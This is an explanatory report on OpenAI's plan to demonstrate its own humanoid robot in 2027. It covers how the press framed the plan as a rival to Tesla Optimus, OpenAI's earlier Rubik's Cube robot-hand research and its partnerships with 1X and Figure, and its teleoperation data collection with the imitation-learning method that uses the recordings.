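# OpenAI's plan to build its own humanoid robot, a rival to Tesla Optimus

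## What Altman announced and what he left open

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It is now a for-profit public benefit corporation worth $730 billion, according to *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, a profile in the business magazine Fortune (Shontell, 2026). In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI expected to demonstrate its own humanoid robot in 2027. Several news outlets compared the plan with Optimus, the humanoid robot that Elon Musk's car company Tesla is developing. At that point OpenAI had not shown a robot or published a specification, price or sale date. In November it dissolved its stand-alone robotics team and moved the work into its main research and applied organisations, but said it still planned to build the robot.

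A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Engineers call a machine's overall shape and size its form factor; a humanoid and a single arm on a workbench are two examples. An actuator, usually a motor with gearing, sensors and control electronics in one unit, moves each joint. A policy controls the actuators. It is a learned function that takes in sensor data, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the robot's next action. To collect examples for training a policy, developers often use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while a computer records the movements. On video, a teleoperated robot can look just like one running on its own policy. OpenAI's main business is general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which it trains for language, code and images and not specifically for robots.

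### The statements, August to October 2026

The plan surfaced on 26 August in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME magazine profile of the company written after long interviews with its leaders. Mossalgue summarized the profile for the newsletter The Rundown in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, writing that Heath had reported OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots. Altman also told Heath that everyone should eventually have a personal robot.

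Heath also runs a technology newsletter called Sources, and Altman was the guest on the first episode of its podcast, released on 1 September. Sources' *Trailer* for the episode lists robots among the topics, along with personal devices and the path to artificial general intelligence. Heath asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, and Altman answered, "Both." humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* quotes his firmest statement, which came next: "We will definitely do a humanoid." Altman said OpenAI would make other form factors too. Because Heath was the reporter for both the TIME profile and the podcast, and the word "definitely" appears in both, the two are better counted as one commitment.

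On the podcast, Altman committed OpenAI to making its own hardware. Until then, it had been unclear whether the company would do so or license a model to existing robot makers. He gave no date, and humanoid.guide, citing Forbes, pointed out that his answer fell short of a product announcement because OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, on the website of the Forbes contributor John Koetsier, summarises Altman's reasoning. Altman considers the robot's "brain" the hardest part, and he favours a human shape because people have built the world for human bodies.

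The date came from an interview with Fortune. Alyson Shontell, the magazine's editor-in-chief, interviewed Altman in San Francisco on Friday 11 September, and Fortune put the video online the next day. A researcher had just resigned from the rival company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and safety took up most of the hour. Altman's remark about a robot made headlines, but Fortune treated it as a side matter. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), which announced the video, listed the risk to humanity, the pace of the models, the possibility of controlling them and OpenAI's postponed stock market listing, but not robots. Robots were also missing from Shontell's account two days later in Fortune's morning newsletter, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, and from the topics at the head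 of the edited transcript, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Russian media reported Altman's remarks within a day. The most widely circulated Russian version came from the technology site iXBT, where Dexter (2026) quoted him on 13 September in *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее». Глава OpenAI анонсировал человекоподобного робота собственной разработки*. In the quotations, translated back into English here, Altman says he thinks OpenAI will have "a really great demonstration" in 2027. He does not expect robots to be walking the streets for another few years, "but we will show something impressive".

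That last phrase, which also supplied the headline, was translated from English into Russian and back. Altman gave the interview in English, the Russian business outlet RBC reported it, and iXBT credits RBC as its source. His own words in the video may well be plainer or more colourful than "something impressive". The translation probably preserves his meaning, but the exact adjective is not reliable enough to draw conclusions from or to quote as his.

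A smaller gap in the same passage is that the sentences Dexter quotes mention a demonstration and robots in general, but not a humanoid. That word comes from the reporter's opening line, which says Altman expects to present the company's humanoid in 2027. The Russian business daily Vedomosti read the remark the same way that day. The summary of its *Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году* (2026) says OpenAI plans to show a demonstration version of a humanoid. After "We will definitely do a humanoid" on 1 September, this is the natural reading.

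A second round of coverage followed in mid-October, shortly after Fortune published its magazine version of the interview. On 17 October Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, led with Altman's view that the brain is harder to make than the body. Three days later several reports repeated the 2027 date. One of them, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026), confused the two interviews. It places the remark on "Fortune magazine's Sources podcast", hosted by Shontell, but Sources is Heath's podcast and Shontell's is *Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry*. A reader who first saw the story in October could easily have taken it for a new announcement, although the date was five weeks old and the commitment to a humanoid was older than that.

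### Who called it a rival to Optimus

The comparison with Tesla appears to come from headline writers. The iXBT headline describes the robot as a future competitor to Tesla Optimus, but neither the article nor its quotes from Altman mention Tesla. Vedomosti ran the same news on the same day without Tesla in its headline. In October, Parvez opened by noting that Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPENG were already working on humanoids, but that was Engadget's context, not a remark by Altman. Ubergizmo listed Tesla, Samsung, Figure AI and BYD as competitors, again in the writer's own words.

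Journalists have a reason to call the robot a rival to Optimus. Musk co-founded OpenAI and has since become its best-known adversary, and Built In, a technology careers site, said the company's move into robotics was likely to extend the rivalry between Musk and Altman. The label fairly describes the market OpenAI would enter, since it and Tesla would both be making general-purpose humanoid robots, but it isn't evidence about the robot itself. Altman's quoted statements set no target relative to Optimus in price, strength, speed or numbers built.

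### A demonstration is not yet a product

Four stages are easy to run together in this story, and reporters have done so.

In a demonstration, a company shows a machine doing a task it chooses, at a time and place it chooses. A prototype is a working machine that engineers build to learn from, and a company may have several without showing any. A product is a machine that a customer can order, with a price, a warranty, instructions, spare parts and a manufacturer responsible for its safety. Volume production also requires a fixed design, suppliers who can deliver actuators and hands by the thousand, and a factory that makes machines that all behave alike.

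Altman promised a demonstration, for which OpenAI will need at least one prototype by some point in 2027. He made no commitment about the prototype's quality. In the same remark, he said robots would be on the streets several years after that, and he did not mention volume production.

Some of the coverage went further than Altman did. The bdnews24 headline, *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), is close to what he said. On the same day, גינזבורג (2026) reported in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, on the Israeli site ynet, that OpenAI planned to present a "first prototype" in 2027, which is a reasonable inference from Altman's words. Сергеева's report for the Russian business site RB.RU, *OpenAI назвала дату выпуска собственного гуманоидного робота*, went much further. According to its headline, OpenAI had named a release date for the robot, although the article's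 summary mentions only a demonstration. Some reports also expressed more certainty than Altman, whose "I think" became a plan in Vedomosti, while Ubergizmo described the demonstration as "slated" and "scheduled".

A convincing prototype can precede a widely used service by many years. Fortune (2025), reporting from a humanoid robot conference near Google's headquarters in California, compared humanoids with self-driving cars. A museum exhibit there showed the prototype car that Google built in 2014. Eleven years later, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, were constantly carrying passengers through the nearby streets. The conference's organiser, an investor named Alaoui who had earlier worked on driver attention systems, thought humanoids were at a similarly early stage. One precedent from another industry is not enough to forecast how quickly robots will develop, and they may progress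 faster because the models behind them are now so much better.

Demonstrations also vary widely in how much they prove. OpenAI could film one robot doing a rehearsed task in a room its engineers had arranged, with a person teleoperating it off camera. Or it could let visitors bring their own objects and choose the task, show the robot without cuts, and publish how often it failed. Altman's words "cool" and "great" set no measurable standard, and he named no task, setting or length of time without human help. Either demonstration would therefore meet his promise, which OpenAI would break only by showing nothing by the end of 2027.

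The table sorts what the statements of August to October disclosed from what they left out.

| Question | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a humanoid? | Yes, along with other form factors | Which machine comes first |
| Design | Human form, in the broad sense | Appearance, height, weight, hands, sensors |
| Legs or wheels | Nothing | Either would fit the word "humanoid" |
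| Purpose | For OpenAI's robots in general: infrastructure first, personal robots later | The first job of the humanoid itself |
| Date | A demonstration in 2027 | Month and place; any date of sale |
| Price | Nothing | Purchase price, rental or subscription |
| Manufacturer | Nothing | Factory, manufacturing partner, production target |

Altman's remark about robots walking the streets does not settle whether OpenAI's robot will have legs, because the remark comes through a translation and concerns robots in general.

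The humanoid's purpose is also hard to establish. iXBT reported that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* says the company plans to build robots that help specialists build infrastructure in the near term, and in the long term envisions "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". The two reports are compatible because that plan covers the whole programme, which includes machines that are not humanoid. On the podcast, Heath asked whether OpenAI was building humanoids or data centre machines, and Altman's answer, "Both", could mean two separate designs. גינזבורג reports that the humanoids will go first into factories and data centres, and Ubergizmo assigns the first production units to industrial infrastructure and construction, but OpenAI may intend a different machine for that work.

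### How 2027 fits Altman's other estimates

In mid-2026, a few months before the Fortune interview, Altman forecast more broadly on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best* that robotics was two to three years away from a moment like the one ChatGPT brought about for language models, 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* explains that ChatGPT took hold because anybody could try it without having to trust an expert's word. For robotics, it says, a viral video of a robot dog doing a trick would not be enough, and ordinary people would have to give a robot a command and watch it do something hard.

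Two to three years from the middle of 2026 would put the ChatGPT-like moment between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029. A demonstration in 2027 would come roughly six months to two and a half years earlier. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI only shows the robot in 2027 and doesn't let the public use it. The moment would come earlier than Altman predicted only if the company gave ordinary users access straight away, and his caution about robots on the streets suggests it won't.

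That caution is harder to date, because "another few years" could run from September 2026 or from the demonstration. The first reading gives about 2029, which matches the later end of the forecast, and the second gives 2030 or later. Even the second need not contradict the forecast, because people could try a robot in a shop or a rented hall well before robots became common outdoors. Altman had sounded more eager in May 2025, when he told Bloomberg in an interview that humanoid robots were coming and "it's gonna feel very sci-fi" (Loreto, 2025, *Sam Altman on humanoid robots*). In the Fortune remark he still expected them, but after a delay.

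How much to trust Altman's date depends partly on how earlier predictions in the field have turned out. In 2022 Musk said that people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", according to Fortune. That range ends in 2027, the year in which Altman hopes to show a robot for the first time. Altman's promise is easier to keep because showing a robot requires much less than selling one to the public.

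Altman's other remarks in 2026 give reasons to expect either a delay or a robot shown on time. On *Invest Like the Best* he blamed himself for a hard year in which OpenAI had pursued too many lines of business at once, and said it was returning sharply to its core work of supplying the best and cheapest AI. A humanoid robot, which needs motors, suppliers and factories, fits poorly with that plan unless OpenAI regards the body mainly as an outlet for its models. In the Fortune interview he said that he would pause or stop AI development if safety required it, which could also delay a robot that depends on those models. But he told Shontell that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027. An impressive robot would be welcome in the year of a stock market listing, so the company has a reason to show one on time whether or not it is close to being useful.

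## OpenAI's earlier robots and its partnerships with 1X and Figure

Much of the case for OpenAI building its own humanoid robot comes from its history in robotics. From 2017 to 2020, a team under cofounder Wojciech Zaremba trained a mechanical hand to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI then closed the team and invested in the humanoid makers 1X and Figure through its venture fund. It later lost Figure as a partner and started hiring roboticists again.

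### Training a hand in simulation

OpenAI chose the Rubik's Cube as a goal in May 2017. Its post *Solving Rubik's Cube* explains that engineers had usually designed a custom robot for each hard task, while people do many hard tasks with one pair of hands. OpenAI reasoned that if a robot hand could learn something as intricate as the cube, the same approach might lead to general-purpose robots. The team bought a Shadow Dexterous Hand rather than building its own. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it is so hard to control. It has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and 20 pairs of tendons pull its joints.

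The team began with an easier task. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) placed a block on the hand's palm and gave the policy a target orientation. Each time the block reached the target, the policy received a new one, until the hand dropped the block. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward at each step was the angle by which the block had turned towards the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the block. About twelve times a second, the policy chose a small change in each joint's angle, and a simpler controller running at roughly a thousand cycles a second carried it out.

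Reinforcement learning needs millions of samples, and a physical hand is too slow and fragile to supply them, so the team trained the policy entirely in a physics simulator. There, 384 computers produced about two years of simulated experience every hour. But the simulator only roughly matched the real hand, because it turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons and treated every surface as rigid. A policy can come to depend on such errors and then fail on the real machine, a loss of performance known as the sim-to-real gap.

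Andrychowicz and colleagues narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by training the policy in many simulations, with physical properties drawn at random at the start of each attempt. The block's size varied by up to 5 percent, while masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. Gravity also varied slightly in strength and direction. The simulator delayed some actions, pushed the block with small random forces and occasionally froze the signal from a tracking marker. The team also varied colours, lighting and camera positions when training the separate network that located the block in camera images. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real hand.

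The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to whichever version of the physics it was in. After it had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, with 80 percent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. All this variety increased the simulated experience the policy needed to reach the same level on the task from about 3 years to about 100, and the real training time from one and a half hours to 50.

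The team then counted how many targets in a row the hand reached, stopping at 50. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the physical hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. On the physical hand, a policy trained without any randomisation had a median of zero, and one trained without the random physics had a median of 2. Randomisation therefore made the transfer possible, although the median still fell by about three quarters between simulation and the physical hand.

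The hand did less well with other objects. After extra training, it managed a median of 5 rotations with an eight-sided prism, and it never got beyond a few with a sphere. Sometimes an object's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not contain. The hand also broke often, most commonly at the wrist joint that carried the biggest load, and Andrychowicz and colleagues counted these breakages among their main difficulties.

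### The Rubik's Cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of random ranges, which had previously taken months of tuning by hand. For each physical property, their program keeps a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, and draws values evenly between them. Both limits start at the value engineers measured on the real hand, so at first there is only one simulation. From time to time, the program sets one property to one of its limits and tests the policy there. It moves that limit outwards by a fixed step if the average result is above an upper threshold, and back in if the result is below a lower threshold. The simulations therefore get more varied only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them. The researchers measured this variety as the average of log(*b* − *a*) over all the properties.

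The team first compared the two methods on the old block task, giving each the same training time. In simulation, policies trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 rotations, and those trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the averages were 2.7 and 13.3. When the team trained the vision network without randomised images, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Good results in a simulator are therefore weak evidence that a robot will work, including any that OpenAI publishes before its 2027 demonstration.

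An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves to solve the cube, and the policy carried them out by flipping the whole cube or turning its top face by 90 degrees. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience on 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers.

The researchers used one fixed scramble of 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips), which is close to the hardest a cube can be. They had the hand scramble a solved cube instead of solving a scrambled one, since this is just as difficult and easier to set up correctly. "Half" meant 22 steps. Each policy had ten trials, and a trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or took more than 128 seconds on a step.

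| Training | How the system read the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

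The best full-scramble result, 20 percent, represents two successes in ten trials. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The bottom row is the most relevant to a household robot, because ordinary objects do not transmit their state over Bluetooth as this cube did. Even in those trials, the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker to help the cameras, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

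*Cube Controversy* reports that critics accused OpenAI of overstating its claim to have taught a robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. Their objection to the wording was fair because conventional software found the solution, but Akkaya and colleagues say so openly and present their work as a problem of sensing and control. The robot hand did show real dexterity, as it could still turn the cube's faces when two of its fingers were tied together, when it wore a rubber glove, and when someone poked it with a toy giraffe. It had not encountered any of these conditions in training. The team filmed these tests but did not measure the success rates.

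### Why OpenAI closed the team

In *What could make AI conscious?*, an episode of the Gradient Dissent podcast released on 3 June 2021, Zaremba revealed that he had recently disbanded OpenAI's robotics team. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, published that July, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had made the decision "last October", meaning October 2020. Some sources therefore date the closure to 2020, when OpenAI made the decision, and others to 2021, when it became public.

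Zaremba's main reason was that data for robots was scarce, and OpenAI's methods made rapid progress where data was plentiful. The team had expected to go far using reinforcement learning on data it generated itself, but by 2021 he had come to prefer pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of existing material. He told Gradient Dissent that pre-training gave "100X cheaper IQ points". OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, had learned to predict the next word of text and could then do many tasks it had not been trained for. There was no similarly large collection of robot movements to train on. The spokesperson gave VentureBeat a related reason, that reinforcement learning with human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's outputs as the reward, was producing faster progress.

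Zaremba still believed in the team's approach to robotics and thought that a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence, and robotics had too many unsolved problems at once. He said this could change with a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or with video models as powerful as the text models of the day. Such video models would need far more computing power and might be too large to control a robot in real time.

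*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers assumed at the start of 2026 that the best way forward in robotics was to build on models such as Sora, the company's video generator. They have since moved towards general-purpose models.

Altman puts more weight on timing. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, quotes him telling Bill Gates on a podcast early that year, "We started robots too early". He said the team had been "dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons", and that OpenAI needed to develop intelligence first and then adapt it to the physical world. Both complaints match the problems in the hand papers. By 2024 OpenAI had the language models that the first team had lacked, so on his account he could return to robotics without calling the closure a mistake.

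### Investing in other companies' robots

OpenAI first came back to robotics as an investor. TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, a contributor's column on a Chinese business site, says that the OpenAI Startup Fund led a $23.5 million round for the Norwegian company 1X in 2023 and still holds shares in it. The column needs some care, since it wrongly says that OpenAI's physical robot hand solved the cube in simulation. It also says that 1X promotes its humanoid, NEO, partly by pointing to a custom OpenAI model. NEO is meant for homes, and Altman wants everyone to have a personal robot one day, so OpenAI may end up competing with a company it part-owns.

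There is too little evidence to rely on a report that OpenAI considered buying 1X outright. In October 2026, TMTPost still described 1X as a separate company that would have to decide whether to keep using another firm's AI, so no purchase had gone through by then.

The Figure deal was larger and more public. On 29 February 2024 Figure, a Californian start-up less than two years old with no commercial product, announced $675 million of funding from investors including Jeff Bezos, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI's fund. OpenAI also agreed to develop specialised models for Figure's humanoids. O'Brien reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. In OpenAI's statement Peter Welinder, a co-author of both hand papers and by then a vice president, spoke of new ways for robots to help in everyday life. TMTPost reports that 13 days after the deal, a Figure robot running an OpenAI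 model was holding a fluent conversation and handling objects on its own.

The collaboration lasted less than a year. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, ended it on 4 February 2025. The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware." He said a company had to develop the AI in-house, along with the machine, to make a robot work in the real world at scale. Two days later he added that language models were getting smarter but also more interchangeable, and had become the smallest part of the problem. The hard part, he said, was designing models that could control a robot's movements at a high rate.

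Adcock's two explanations do not quite fit together. If language models are a commodity, a robot maker can buy one cheaply from any supplier, as it buys cameras, and need only build the movement control itself. According to The Decoder, Figure gave up OpenAI's models for vision and speech. The split therefore shows that Figure no longer needed a special partner for seeing and talking, but it is weak evidence on whether an outside company could supply movement control. Adcock was also promoting his own product, and promised to show something unprecedented within 30 days.

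According to TMTPost, Adcock made a more specific complaint in March 2026, saying that OpenAI could not keep up the daily and weekly presence that hardware work requires and preferred to use simulation instead. OpenAI's first robotics team did train in simulation, but it also spent years repairing and modifying a physical robot hand, so the preference Adcock describes, if he is right about it, was not simply inherited from that project.

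OpenAI's side of the break is largely missing from these sources. The Decoder quotes nobody from the company, and Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, which describes about a year of joint work on language models for robots, also relies on Adcock's account. But OpenAI was already preparing an alternative. Shao writes that it rebuilt a robotics team in 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* says the company began advertising robotics jobs again in January, the month before the split. The Decoder suggested at the time that the timing might not be a coincidence, because OpenAI planned to develop hardware too. The dates are consistent with Adcock leaving because his supplier was becoming a rival, or with OpenAI starting to hire because it saw the partnership failing.

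### Owning both the brain and the body

OpenAI has now adopted half of Adcock's position, as it intends to make the robot as well as the AI. The best argument for making both is access to the data Zaremba lacked before the 2020 closure. A robot in use records what it attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result, and humanoid.guide points out that a company with its own fleet would have direct access to these records, including those of failures. A company that supplies only the model depends on its customers to share them, and a customer can leave, as Figure did.

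OpenAI's experiments also offer a technical argument for controlling the hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block policy on their updated equipment, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. They attributed the drop to changes they had since made to the hand and the simulator. If modest changes to one hand can reduce performance this much, a team that controls the hardware has an advantage, because it knows what has changed and can retrain.

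The same paper also contains evidence for the opposite view. The policies trained on a much wider range of simulated physics transferred far better, although nobody had tuned the setup for that task. In simulation, the best cube policy even adjusted when a joint stopped working halfway through a trial, though it never fully recovered its earlier performance. This suggests that a model with sufficiently varied training might control many different bodies, which would make building one's own less important.

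Several companies, including Physical Intelligence and Skild, are betting that they can supply the AI for robots that other firms build. Skild is the better test because it has customers. TMTPost says it reached annualised revenue of $100 million within ten months, from more than 60 paying clients, although the figure is an unaudited projection from current sales. Those clients are outsourcing their robots' AI, which Adcock said could not work. But about 90 percent of Skild's revenue comes from manipulation and only a tenth from moving the lower body, and its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, admits that humanoids are a weak spot. In April 2026 Skild also bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, which gave it hardware of its own, already in use, and the customers who use it.

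Physical Intelligence provides less evidence about the business. Investors valued it at $5.6 billion in November 2025. TMTPost says it has no revenue and no product on sale, whereas Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* describes it as selling a robot brain that works with many types of machine. Its technical results are encouraging. TMTPost reports that the company's April 2026 model succeeded at some tasks about 86 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for professional robot operators.

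Investors have backed the integrated approach at least as generously. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion at the time of the OpenAI deal to $39 billion in September 2025, seven months after it ended the partnership. Neither valuation proves that a robot works reliably. Building the body is also expensive, and companies have often given up. VentureBeat noted in 2021 that Rethink Robotics had shut down after failing to find a buyer, that Honda had retired its humanoid Asimo after more than a decade of work, and that Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to SoftBank to Hyundai.

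Shao reports that OpenAI now believes its general-purpose models can be applied directly to robots, without a separate team to build a specialised brain. If a model like GPT-6 Astra can run machines it was not designed around, the claim that a robot's brain and body must be developed together becomes much weaker, and OpenAI could sell the model to every robot maker instead of competing with them. The main reason to build its own humanoid would then be to collect data, and one or two demonstration robots would not supply much.

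## How OpenAI collects data to train robots

OpenAI can collect robot data without a humanoid. Since February 2025, it has been recording people as they operate robotic arms in San Francisco. OpenAI closed its first robotics team because it lacked data, and these recordings provide some of what it needs. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* revealed the work in January 2026, citing unnamed insiders. They described a laboratory in the same building as OpenAI's finance team, where around 100 data collectors were teaching a robotic arm household tasks as part of a larger effort to build a humanoid. The laboratory had more than quadrupled in size since it opened, and OpenAI planned a second one in Richmond, California. The company declined to comment.

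Gizmochina, a technology news site, reports that the laboratory runs 24 hours a day, that its tasks include putting bread in a toaster and folding clothes, and that the work focuses on low-cost arms rather than complete humanoids. Arms are a sensible place to start, because most housework depends on the arms and hands, and an arm bolted to a table cannot fall over. But the recordings contain no data on walking or balance. They are also specific to the joints of one particular arm, so OpenAI would have to convert them, or record new ones, for a humanoid whose arms bend in different places.

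Adcock's complaint that OpenAI preferred simulation is hard to reconcile with its laboratory, where 100 people operate physical robot arms in shifts. The laboratory opened in the same month that Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI, so the complaint may have been true before then.

The best figure for the number of staff is still Business Insider's, about 100 collectors in January 2026. Later accounts differ, but the differences look like retelling errors rather than growth. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) also gave roughly 100 collectors, and added that sources called robotics exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission. Gizmochina reported around 100 collectors and at least a dozen engineers operating the arms. RazomUA's *OpenAI Teaches Robots Simple Tasks*, a Ukrainian article that credits the Chinese site IT Home,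 reported "more than a hundred operators" and at least 12 engineers. Somebody may have added the two groups together.

Many of these people probably do not work for OpenAI directly. In a job advertisement titled *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, OpenAI sought someone to run "a large managed workforce" through a services partner. OpenAI's headcount would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the operation.

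### The Richmond building

Grandview Independent's *OpenAI signs lease at Richmond's Portside Commerce Center* cites a lease in the name of OpenAI OpCo LLC, which the county recorded on 9 March 2026, for a 202,371-square-foot (about 18,800-square-metre) industrial warehouse in Richmond. The Real Deal's *OpenAI grabs more Bay Area space in Richmond* (2026) gives the size as 202,400 square feet, apparently rounded. The port director, Charles Gerard, however, told the local news site Richmondside that Brookfield Properties was the official lessee and that OpenAI was subleasing the whole building.

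It is less clear what the building is for. Gerard understood that OpenAI would develop and test software and hardware there, and he ruled out a data centre. The company told Richmond's mayor, Eduardo Martinez, that the site would operate day and night and bring 730 jobs, though he did not know how many would be new hires. Both accounts fit Business Insider's earlier report of a second robotics laboratory in the city, but Richmondside does not quote either man mentioning robots.

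The building has a power supply of about 15 megawatts, according to an article on the website of the property developer TMG Partners, far more than an ordinary warehouse of that size needs. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, because the supply dates from an earlier tenant, the battery maker Moxion. A robotics laboratory would use only a fraction of it, since even 1,000 recording stations drawing a generous 2 kilowatts each would need 2 megawatts. The supply is also too small for one of the large clusters on which companies train AI models, which often require 50 to more than 100 megawatts, according to the same article.

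### One recording, step by step

Suppose an operator is recording how to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The operator works at a station, which consists of a robot, sensors, a computer and an operator interface, according to *Technical Program Manager, Robotics Data Acquisition*, Built In's copy of another OpenAI advertisement. Someone first places the bread and the toaster within reach of the robot's arm.

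The operator then takes hold of the controller. Gizmochina reports that the laboratory uses GELLO, a small 3D-printed copy of a robotic arm. *GELLO* (2023) describes how to build a controller with the same joints, in the same order, as a given robot, using printed parts and cheap off-the-shelf motors that together cost less than $300. Its designers made versions for three commercial arms, the UR5, the xArm and the Franka, and published the designs so that others could build them.

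The Franka arm, for example, has seven joints, so its smaller GELLO controller has seven too. When the operator bends the controller's elbow by ten degrees, the computer reads the new angle and sends it to the Franka as a target, and the Franka's motors bend its elbow to match a moment later. Engineers call this leader-follower control.

A common alternative is to hold a virtual reality controller and let software work out how the arm should move to follow it. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) describes two drawbacks of this method. A seven-jointed arm can reach the same point with its elbow high or low, so the hand's position does not determine the joints' positions. The arm can also reach a singularity, a pose in which no movement of the joints can move the hand in some direction. With GELLO, the operator sets every joint directly and can feel the arm's limits. In GELLO's user study,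 people collected demonstrations more reliably and efficiently with it than with virtual reality controllers or 3D mice. The study compared only low-cost devices, so it does not show that GELLO matches a leader arm as expensive as the robot. The basic GELLO controller also gives the operator little sense of how hard the robot is pressing, which *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* tries to fix by adding force feedback.

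While the arm moves, the computer saves a record many times a second. OpenAI has not published its format, but in this kind of work each record usually pairs an observation with an action. The observation contains the camera images and the current joint positions, and the action contains the joint positions the operator commanded next. At 20 records a second, a 30-second attempt at the toaster would produce 600 records.

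OpenAI then filters out useless attempts, such as those where the bread fell on the floor, a camera lost its signal or the operator hesitated for ten seconds. Its engineers evidently spend much effort on this, since the duties in OpenAI's job listing for a *Robotics Software Engineer* include visualising the data and controlling its quality. Someone then puts the bread back, perhaps in a slightly different place, and the operator starts again.

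### Learning from the recordings

In imitation learning, developers train a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. If *o* is an observation, *a* the action the operator took and θ the adjustable numbers inside the policy, training searches for the θ that maximises

Σ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)

where the sum runs over every recorded pair. The term π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action at step *t* when it receives the same images and joint positions. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula selects the policy under which the whole set of demonstrations is most likely. According to *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation*, researchers have used even this simple method, starting from teleoperated data, to put mobile robots to work in offices.

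The objective rewards the policy for copying the operator, including any bad habits, whether or not the task succeeds. It can also fail when good operators work differently. If half of them steer the gripper to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, a simple policy that predicts the average action will drive the gripper straight into the obstacle. Operators therefore need to use consistent methods, or the policy must be able to represent several distinct choices.

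A second weakness is that errors accumulate. During training, the policy only receives observations that followed from a skilled person's actions. When it controls the arm itself, its own actions determine what the cameras record next. If it moves the bread a centimetre too far to the left, the cameras record a scene slightly unlike any in the demonstrations. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the situations in its training data.

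Small risks add up quickly over many steps. If each step has a probability *p* of ending the attempt, the chance of completing *T* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 1 percent chance of failure per step, about 37 percent of attempts last 100 steps, which is only five seconds of movement at 20 steps a second. To complete all 600 steps of the toaster task nine times in ten, the policy must make a fatal error no more than about once in 5,700 steps.

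This assumes that every step is equally risky, but in practice the risk rises once the policy has strayed. Suppose instead that a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of going astray at each step and that every later action is wrong too. It would then get about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and nearly four times as many, about 19, in a 200-step task. But many mistakes are harmless, and a good policy can detect that it has missed the slot and try again. It can learn this only if the training data include such recoveries, so flawless demonstrations are less useful than they look. One remedy is to let the policy run, have an operator take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training set.

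### How much 100 operators could record

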